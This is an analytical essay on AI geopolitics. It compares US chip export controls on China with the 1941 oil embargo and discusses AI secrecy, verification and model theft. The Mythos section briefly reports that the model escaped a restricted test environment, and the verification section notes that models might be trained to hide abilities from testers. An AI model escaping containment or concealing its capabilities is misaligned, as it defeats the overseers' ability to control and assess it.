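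At the same meeting, Japan's leaders gave their diplomats until the end of November to reach a settlement. Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States resumed oil sales and stopped obstructing Japan in China. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, considered a three-month arrangement with some oil for civilian use, but dropped it after China objected strongly. On 26 November he proposed instead that Japan withdraw from both China and Indochina. The Japanese carriers had already sailed for Hawaii, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. The Emperor approved the war on 1 December, and Japan attacked on the 7th.

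### Did the embargo cause the war?

Copeland treats Japan as a strong case for his theory. Japan's leaders had grown more pessimistic about trade during the 1930s, and the embargo removed most of the hope they had left. In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Scott Sagan, another political scientist, rejects the popular view that these leaders were irrational. He describes their long and painful debate over two repugnant alternatives. They knew the United States was far stronger, but they gambled that early victories would bring a negotiated peace, because the other choice was to run out of fuel and then accept whatever terms Washington offered.

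Other historians argue that Japan's expansion caused both the embargo and the war. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the expansion to army officers who had seen what blockade did to Germany in the First World War and wanted an empire that could supply itself. Their war in China instead made Japan more dependent on American oil. Japan had resolved to risk war before Roosevelt froze its assets, and it could have recovered its oil supply by giving up conquests it had no right to.

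The United States was also building a huge navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Japan would therefore have had a motive for an early war even with ample oil.

The two readings explain different things. Japan's expansion explains why the United States imposed an embargo and why Japan could not accept the terms for ending it. But the embargo explains much better than expansion does why cautious men such as Nagano, who would not promise the Emperor victory, wanted to fight that winter. The earlier bans had not had this effect. After losing American scrap metal in 1940, Japan looked for other supplies and kept buying oil.

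### From a few generations ahead to "as large of a lead as possible"

The American rules of October 2022 restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips and to the machines for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Officials justified the rules mainly by pointing to the military uses of AI. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal falls short of a monopoly, but it sets no upper limit on the lead, so a rival cannot tell where the restrictions will stop.

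Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently. This belief gave them a much broader reason to hold China back than keeping chips out of its missiles.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. In 2023 the government closed a gap that had let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China products just below the limits. In January 2025 Biden extended licensing to the whole world. Donald Trump's administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, that April. In May it announced that it would not enforce Biden's rule, and in July it reversed its decision on the H20.

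In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip. The chip was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The formal rule followed in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions, including a 25% tariff, testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

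China then held up the trade. The United States approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s. In July an American official told Congress that very few had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

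Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The company gave no reason, according to Financial Express.

The day before, the United States had announced a new rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a company anywhere in the world now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese customer more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

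Chinese firms had rented about 30% of the AI computing available to them, by one analyst's estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, expected this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Tencent's president said the loss of rented computing "sets everyone back in China".

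### How China has responded

China has responded to the chip controls mainly by trying to reduce its reliance on American chips. Its main state investment fund for semiconductors raised about $47 billion in May 2024, more than in either of its earlier rounds. But the fund dates from 2014 and raised about $29 billion in 2019, so China was trying to become self-sufficient well before the controls began in October 2022. Some of that earlier spending followed American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. The controls probably added urgency and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

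Chip production is still a bottleneck for China. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity in late 2026, and The Straits Times reports that buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC's total capacity had grown by about 10% in a year, according to figures in the state-run Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), but most of that capacity is for ordinary chips. An industry analyst quoted in the article said the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, remain a bottleneck.

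Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. American officials had made similar claims earlier, according to the same article. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military reportedly bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

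China has also restricted exports. In August 2023, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to American buyers. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, it placed controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and weapons, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. It widened these controls that October, after the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

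This worked fairly well. The two governments reached a truce within weeks. The United States suspended its new blacklist rule, and China suspended its wider rare-earth controls and its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension of the ban until 27 January 2027, but its general licensing rules and its ban on sales for American military use remain. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their earlier level, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

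After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But two days later Xi Jinping gave Trump a very warm welcome in Shenzhen and held back the minerals ban. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains this as an attempt to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 November China announced controls on exports of advanced humanoid robots, and that its companies had made 97% of the year's shipments of them. The United States had restricted foreign-made robots some months earlier.

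In four years, the controls have led China to spend, smuggle, retaliate and bargain, but there is no public sign that they have led it to prepare an attack.

### How close is the comparison with 1941?

| Condition | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | About 80% of its oil was American | Nvidia had 55% of China's AI-chip market in 2025 |
| Stocks that run down | Two years' supply, or eighteen months in a war | Chips keep working for years, but rented computing can stop at once |
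| No substitute | Very little synthetic oil | Chinese chips, which are scarce and less capable |
| A target within reach | Oil fields in the Dutch East Indies | Taiwan's chip factories, which might not work after an invasion |
| No acceptable terms | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | No clear terms, though bargaining has loosened some rules |

The most important difference between oil and chips is that a navy burns its oil and has to replace it, whereas a data centre can use the same chips for years. Suppose China has a million AI chips and adds 300,000 a year after retiring old ones, while the United States has 10 million and doubles its stock every year. After two years, China has 1.6 million and the United States has 40 million. China's share of the two countries' total has fallen from about 9% to under 4%, but it can do more with AI than it could before.

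The oil embargo meant Japan's ships would stop by a certain date, while China under chip controls faces a widening gap with the United States. That gap is frightening only if it would be large enough to let the United States dominate China. A government that expected an intelligence explosion might see its start as a similar deadline. Chip controls would then put pressure on China much as the oil embargo did on Japan, even if China's stock of chips was still growing. The rule on rented computing is also closer to an oil embargo than the earlier controls were, because it can take away capacity that Chinese companies already use.

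China has more ways to retaliate than Japan did. Japan's largest export to the United States was raw silk, and American women could already buy nylon stockings instead of silk ones. The United States cannot replace Chinese gallium and rare earths nearly as quickly, so China can respond to a US export ban by banning exports of those materials.

Nuclear weapons make a war much more destructive. Japan's leaders hoped to win early, fortify what they had taken and wait for the Americans to tire, but a Chinese leader who attacked American forces would risk losing cities within hours.

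The terms for lifting the controls are less reassuring. Japan found Hull's terms unacceptable, but it knew what they were. If the United States wants to keep as large a lead as possible, China may have no way to end the controls except to stop being a rival. In practice, the United States has traded away some of the controls, which gives China a reason to keep talking.

The frequent reversals also matter under Copeland's theory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for years that selling more chips to Chinese firms would keep them dependent on American technology, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026). Japan would have welcomed a similar offer of oil, but China left most of the H200s in Hong Kong. It wanted to protect its own chipmakers and, according to Engadget, worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the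 chips. Refusing them also makes sense if it expects Washington to change its policy again.

### Do chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including the H200. China claims Taiwan as its territory. A war there would probably stop production, whoever won, because the factories need a constant supply of foreign parts, materials and expertise.

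In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that export controls reduce the harm China would suffer if TSMC's factories closed. A country that cannot buy TSMC's chips loses less from a closure than one that can, while its rival still loses a great deal. Suppose China would lose 4 units from a closure if it could buy the chips freely and 1 if it could not. The United States would lose 6 either way, and Beijing counts each unit of American loss as half a unit of gain. A closure would then leave China 1 unit worse off under free trade but 2 units better off under a ban.

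*Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, suggests that Taiwan could deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. The threat is weaker if China has already learned to do without them.

There is also a good argument that the controls restrain China. It still gets useful chips through licensed sales, smuggling and foreign data centres, and its own factories rely on imported machines and spare parts. A war would end almost all of this at once. As long as the controls keep China from building a self-sufficient chip industry, it needs peace to stay in the AI race. An invasion would not solve China's problem the way capturing oil wells could have solved Japan's, because Chinese engineers could not simply restart the captured factories.

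Restrictions on chips and on chipmaking machines may therefore have opposite effects. Barring China from buying TSMC's chips reduces its stake in the company's factories, while denying it the machines keeps it dependent on foreign supplies for longer. Thompson favours selling China more chips and tightening the controls on equipment. The H200 policy partly did this, but it works only if China buys the chips.

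*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends making chips in the United States as protection against the risks around Taiwan. But domestic production would also reduce what the United States stood to lose in a war over Taiwan, and perhaps its willingness to fight one.

I doubt that chips alone would decide whether China invades Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders would have to weigh the military odds, American intervention and their own hold on power. The gain of 2 in the example would be trivial compared with the harm from a nuclear war. Thompson's argument would matter more if China's leaders already thought an invasion nearly worthwhile, or if they believed Taiwan's chips were about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

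### The case for buying time

Defenders of chip controls can accept most of this and still prefer the controls to the alternatives. A ban on sales doesn't kill anyone, and the United States can tighten or relax it. It doesn't require striking a laboratory or threatening another nuclear power, which might test the threat. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for tighter controls, saying that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In his view, the controls give democracies time to build a lead.

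The history of 1941 also offers some support for denial. The United States sold Japan oil for the first four years of Japan's war in China. The trade did not make Japan peaceful, and it helped Japan build the oil reserves that its fleet later used. If China's leaders are as ambitious as the deterrence model assumes, selling China chips now could make it more dangerous later.

The controls may also slow Chinese companies. Tencent has said reduced access to computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan AI model, and Alibaba has said it may scale back its plans for data centres. In Powell's theory, a slow change is also less dangerous than a sudden one because it leaves time to bargain. But the United States benefits only if it uses that time, for instance to make its own systems safer or to reach an agreement with China. China can use the same time to replace what it can no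 longer buy. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that he would rather see the controls as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves".

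## What do rivals infer from a secret AI project?

When a government or company develops AI in secret, its rivals have to guess how far it has got, and they may have to act before they learn whether they guessed right. By contrast, the United States publishes its chip controls, so Chinese officials can read the rules and plan around them. Secrecy protects a project from thieves and attackers, but it also gives rivals a reason to plan for the worst, because being unprepared for a real breakthrough could harm them far more than preparing for an imaginary one.

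### Preparing for an unlikely breakthrough

A government that suspects its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough in AI can have reason to prepare even if it thinks the breakthrough is unlikely. In a simple example, the government loses 100 if the breakthrough comes and it has done nothing. It can spend 2 on preparations, such as a faster AI programme and better-protected missiles, which would reduce that loss to 40. If it gives the breakthrough a probability of q, its expected loss is 100q if it does nothing and 2 + 40q if it prepares, so preparing is better whenever q is above about 3.3%. At 5%, the expected losses are 5 and 4, so the government prepares even though it thinks there is a 95% chance that the spending will be wasted.

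A government needs much stronger suspicions to attack. If attacking causes a loss of 30 and reliably prevents the breakthrough, q must be above 70% for attacking to be better than preparing. This threshold assumes the government knows what to prepare for. If it doesn't, and its preparations would reduce the loss only to 90, attacking becomes the best choice once q is above about 31%. Hiding what a project is building may therefore be more dangerous than hiding when it will finish.

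Preparations also worsen the security dilemma, because a government that speeds up its own AI programme as insurance gives its rival a reason to consider doing the same.

### The German bomb, the silent journals and the missile gap

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled to the United States feared that Hitler would get the first atomic bomb. President Roosevelt approved an American programme in October 1941. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942. Its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Germany continued a small research effort in secret. American scientists inferred that it was still racing, and the US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months after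 the German decision. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team finally found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. By then the Americans had built most of their factories, and they continued the project.

The essay suggests that the Americans' mistaken fear of a German bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, though this is speculative. The fear was reasonable in 1941, when Germany had an active programme. It became a mistake in 1942, but secrecy kept the Americans from finding out.

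The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a more accurate conclusion. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign physics journals for responses to a discovery about fission that he and a colleague had published in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Flyorov correctly inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April to say so. American physicists had agreed to withhold their fission papers so that Germany could not use them. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that September, though the letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on atomic research there.

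Flyorov could learn something from the silence because physicists normally published. An observer might think there is a 10% chance that a foreign laboratory is close to a breakthrough, and expect any laboratory in that position to stop publishing. If 30% of laboratories that are not close to a breakthrough also stop, the observer should raise the estimate to 27% when the laboratory stops publishing. If 90% of them do, the estimate should rise only to 11%. AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so their silence is weaker evidence than physicists' silence was in 1942, though a company that suddenly stopped publishing would still attract attention.

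The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was another false alarm. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning missiles out "like sausages" while hiding how few he had. Analysts in the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that he would almost certainly have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, but in September 1961 a new American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs, against about 40 American ones.

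Khrushchev's secrecy and bluffing helped cause the American build-up he had most reason to fear. But he could hardly have reassured Washington by letting inspectors into his bases, because they would have discovered how weak his forces were. When an American official revealed in a speech in October 1961 that the United States knew about this weakness, Khrushchev may have taken it as a deliberate humiliation. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

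These cases don't show how often such fears are wrong, because they were chosen as examples of mistaken races. The essay also acknowledges errors in the other direction. American analysts once expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

### Can suspicion alone cause a war?

In the theories of Fearon and Powell, states can usually see a shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments, which a state chooses to make and may be able to hide. If its rival could see every investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from making a dangerous one, and there would be peace. But if the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before anyone can stop it. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

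A simplified example shows why some of these attacks would hit a state that was not arming. The rival loses 10 if the other state secretly completes a new weapon, and it can prevent this by attacking, which loses it 2. With no evidence either way, it attacks if it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 20%. The other state can't arm more often than that without inviting an attack. But it won't always refrain either, because the rival would then never attack, and secret arming would become tempting. In equilibrium, the state arms about one time in five and the rival occasionally attacks. Four out of five of those attacks hit a state that was not arming. If the rival lost only 1 by attacking, nine out of ten would.

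When states lose little by attacking, secret arming is therefore rarer, but a larger share of the attacks are mistaken. This is worrying for AI because a state would lose far less by launching a cyberattack on a data centre than by going to war.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* examines how states behave when they must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than in models where states know what shifts are coming, because states allow for uncertainty and keep updating their estimates. A government that has watched a rival's AI improve steadily may expect the trend to continue and see no need to act this year. But if it suspects a hidden project, it can infer much less from the trend in public models.

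Debs and Monteiro's argument might imply that the leading AI state should open its laboratories to show rivals they have nothing to fear, but states have rarely been willing to do anything like this.

### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave everyone better off. A state could ease its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect whatever it wanted, but inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

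How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. In a simple version of one model, a state receives benefits worth 4 by keeping the agreement. It can try to arm in secret at a cost of 0.2. The attempt has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 10, so cheating gains the state 0.8 on average. The state loses the 4 if it succeeds, because the new weapon ends the agreement, or if it fails and its rival detects the attempt. If the rival detects a failed attempt with probability t, the expected loss is 4 × (0.1 + 0.9t), which exceeds the gain when t is above about 11%. Satellites and spies might achieve that detection rate without inspectors. If success were worth 30, t would have to be above about 67%. An AI monopoly would be an exceptionally large prize, so an agreement not to seek one would need unusually intrusive monitoring.

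Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms competitions that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it no longer had much to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced the outside world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes for good, and this doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on arms without them. States did agree to limit large warships, because spies could count those from outside. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

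In earlier research on which technologies make this problem worst, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

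| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

In their 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI, including AGI, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They reject the popular proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A country that admits inspectors to a nuclear power station reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. But to verify what a general-purpose AI model is for, they argue, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners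 use it, which could expose both military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

The argument is strongest for limits on how a country uses AI and weaker for limits on its computing power, because large data centres are easier for spies to count, as warships were.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

AI companies test new models before releasing them, and can also use them internally during that time. If two laboratories release equally good models on the same day, but one has been using its model for eight months and the other for two, outsiders see a tie when the first laboratory is six months ahead. Released models therefore give a rival only a minimum estimate of a company's capabilities. This matters most for an intelligence explosion, which could begin entirely inside a company. A foreign government might see nothing unusual until the process was well advanced.

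Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to announce them. Events in 2026 partly support this. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was unusually good at finding software security flaws. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video library and escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but shared a limited version with organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for defensive work.

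Restricting the release has a good safety reason, since criminals could use such a model to break into hospitals or banks. But a foreign government then learns that a dangerous capability exists without being able to test it or use it to find weaknesses in its own systems. In the earlier example, the announcement raises the rival's q while making its preparations less useful. American companies can repair their systems first. Their repairs to shared open-source software also protect Chinese users, but they don't fix software that only China uses.

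The American government blocked Anthropic's AI model Mythos in June and two weeks later allowed the company to supply it to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

### How China read the restrictions

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese technology media first reacted to Mythos with slightly grudging respect. One outlet even published a defence of Anthropic's decision not to release it, but ChinaTalk also found concern that the restricted programme put China at a disadvantage.

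Chinese officials seem to have been more worried. In July, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that officials had met with Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting access, and described this as mirroring the American restrictions. If the report is right, American secrecy may have encouraged Chinese secrecy, although Beijing also had its own reasons to protect its companies' work.

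In August, people familiar with the matter said that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar models as possible offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. They also said China was preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but planned no immediate action against American ones. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi* and The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* both carry these claims. The Standard credits them to Bloomberg, so both articles probably repeat a single report from unnamed sources.

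Stronger evidence came in September, when China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, describes his statement as a rare official article that listed six dangers of AI. A security minister has an interest in stressing foreign threats, but Chen made this claim under his own name. None of these reports shows that China changed a budget or started a project because of Mythos. So far they describe an anxious government preparing to retaliate economically, not one considering an attack.

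Suspicion that American AI companies serve the American state predates these restrictions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. According to Xiao, the researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's capabilities and American state power, and treated private companies' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

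AlphaGo was hardly secret. It played its most famous matches in public, including one in China, and DeepMind published papers explaining how it worked. DeepMind was also based in London, though Google owned it. So the Chinese researchers' conclusion can't have depended on secrecy alone. It also may not reflect the views of China's leaders, since the researchers worked for the military and may have hoped that a foreign threat would bring them more funding.

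American analysts make similar assumptions about China. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI, says that the Communist Party removes the boundaries between the state, the military and private business, and treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of great-power competition. Yet Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of many of these systems. Openness about a model may do little to reassure a rival that worries mainly about who controls the company.

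### The case for keeping AI projects secret

In the same expected-cost example, secrecy can prevent an attack. A rival that thinks a breakthrough has a 5% chance will only prepare, but it would attack if the leader proved that a breakthrough was coming. A leader with a large and growing advantage may therefore be safer if nobody knows about it. Competitors can also become less careful when they know exactly how close everyone is, as in some of the race models.

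Openness has other drawbacks. Publishing a method helps rivals who are behind catch up, and revealing where a project's chips and staff are helps anyone who wants to steal from it or attack it. Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, accepts that sharing technology and developing it openly may reduce rivals' suspicions, but warns that it will also tend to improve their ability to attack.

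The main weakness of the case for secrecy is that the secret has to last. If a rival discovers a hidden project when it is nearly finished, it has less time to bargain and good reason to think that the leader meant to deceive it. The Manhattan Project's leaders guarded its secrets carefully, but Soviet spies still learned enough to help their country catch up. Hiding a real breakthrough also causes problems for projects that have made none, because rivals can no longer assume that a quiet laboratory has nothing to hide.

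Openness also does not guarantee that rivals will believe what they see. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were cheating and, at least partly for that reason, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### What a developer can show without giving away the model

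A developer can disclose how many advanced chips a data centre contains and how much electricity the site uses without revealing the model weights. Rivals can check some of this from satellite pictures. They can use the figures to estimate the largest model the site could train, but not to learn what the model is for.

Inspectors might also be able to verify how a developer used its chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights they are training. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the weights but changes if they change. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could check whether those records reproduced the fingerprints, using equipment that kept the weights on the developer's premises. The method would need secure chips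 and a reliable inventory of where they are, so rival governments could not adopt it immediately.

Independent testers could run a model on the developer's own computers and publish what it can do without revealing the model's secrets. Such tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because testers may not find the right way to bring the ability out, or the developer may have trained the model to hide it. Accurate results can also alarm a rival. A test showing that a model can hack into power stations, for example, is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

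Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or adding markers that outsiders can verify. Inspectors would then need less access to everything else. But a government could still run a military system on unmarked civilian machines, and the greater the advantage it expected from AI, the more tempting this would be.

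All these methods work only for projects that a country has declared. To rule out a hidden one, a rival would need a fairly complete account of the country's advanced chips, including smuggled chips and those its companies rented abroad. Such an account would be most useful while powerful AI still needs very large data centres. If better algorithms allowed a much smaller site to do the same work, a rival with an accurate count of the large sites would be less sure that it hadn't missed a project.

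## Would rivals steal from or sabotage a leading AI project?

A government that can't tell how advanced another country's AI project is may send spies to find out, and spies who get close enough to study a model may also be able to copy it. Theft is the least risky response to a bid for AI monopoly, because it destroys nothing and the leader may not notice. It also gives the rival some of what the leader has. Sabotage is riskier, but a rival that couldn't make good use of a stolen model might prefer it.

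### What thieves can take

A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model without training it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But the main public accusations of 2025 and 2026 concern stolen methods and copied behaviour, not stolen weights.

In the best-proven case, which concerns methods, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* calls this the first American conviction on economic espionage charges specific to AI. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, prosecutors said that the files described Google's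 AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and that Ding was secretly working for two Chinese companies at the time. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The conviction doesn't show that the Chinese government sent Ding, who also stood to make money from his own start-up.

Rivals can copy a model's behaviour without a break-in by using distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a strong model and training a weaker one on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a cheaper version of their own model. Just Security, a law and policy website, explains that the distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026 were different because the copiers used fraudulent accounts and deliberately got around the developers' defences.

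In April 2026 the White House accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six companies of such copying: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' allegation that the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The agencies called this copying, known as distillation, "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

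These are official accusations, not court findings. The agencies said the Chinese government likely knew about the copying, but they did not say the government had ordered it.

It is unclear how much the copying helped. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in 2026 that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies said that Z.AI had copied reasoning from both companies' models. Even if both claims are true, they don't show how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from copying rather than Z.AI's own research.

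Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, a rival needs the weights or an insider's help to copy it.

### What theft does to the race

Theft can make an attack less likely because it narrows the leader's advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that if a rival can still steal weights well into an intelligence explosion, the leader may never get far enough ahead to justify an attack. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

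In the worked example of a declining rival, war was worth 3 to the rival after subtracting its losses of 1, while waiting was worth only 1.45. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of stealing enough to keep its original strength. Its later years are worth 3.6 if the theft succeeds and 0.45 if it fails, for an average of about 2.03. Adding the 1 that the leader can offer this year makes waiting worth about 3.03, slightly more than fighting, so the chance of theft is just enough to prevent this war.

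But weights are less useful without chips. If AI systems are doing the research, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model. The stolen model would also go out of date quickly during an intelligence explosion, so the rival would have to keep stealing newer ones.

Theft may also make the leader more secretive and hurried. After the September accusations, Nick Andersen, acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, urged companies to protect their models from campaigns that "threaten to close the gap". Companies can check customers' identities or quietly give suspected copiers worse answers. To protect weights and methods, they must let fewer people see them, which also gives rivals less evidence about the project.

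A leader that expects to lose its advantage within months has less reason to spend that time on safety. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is 0.5 and theft cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

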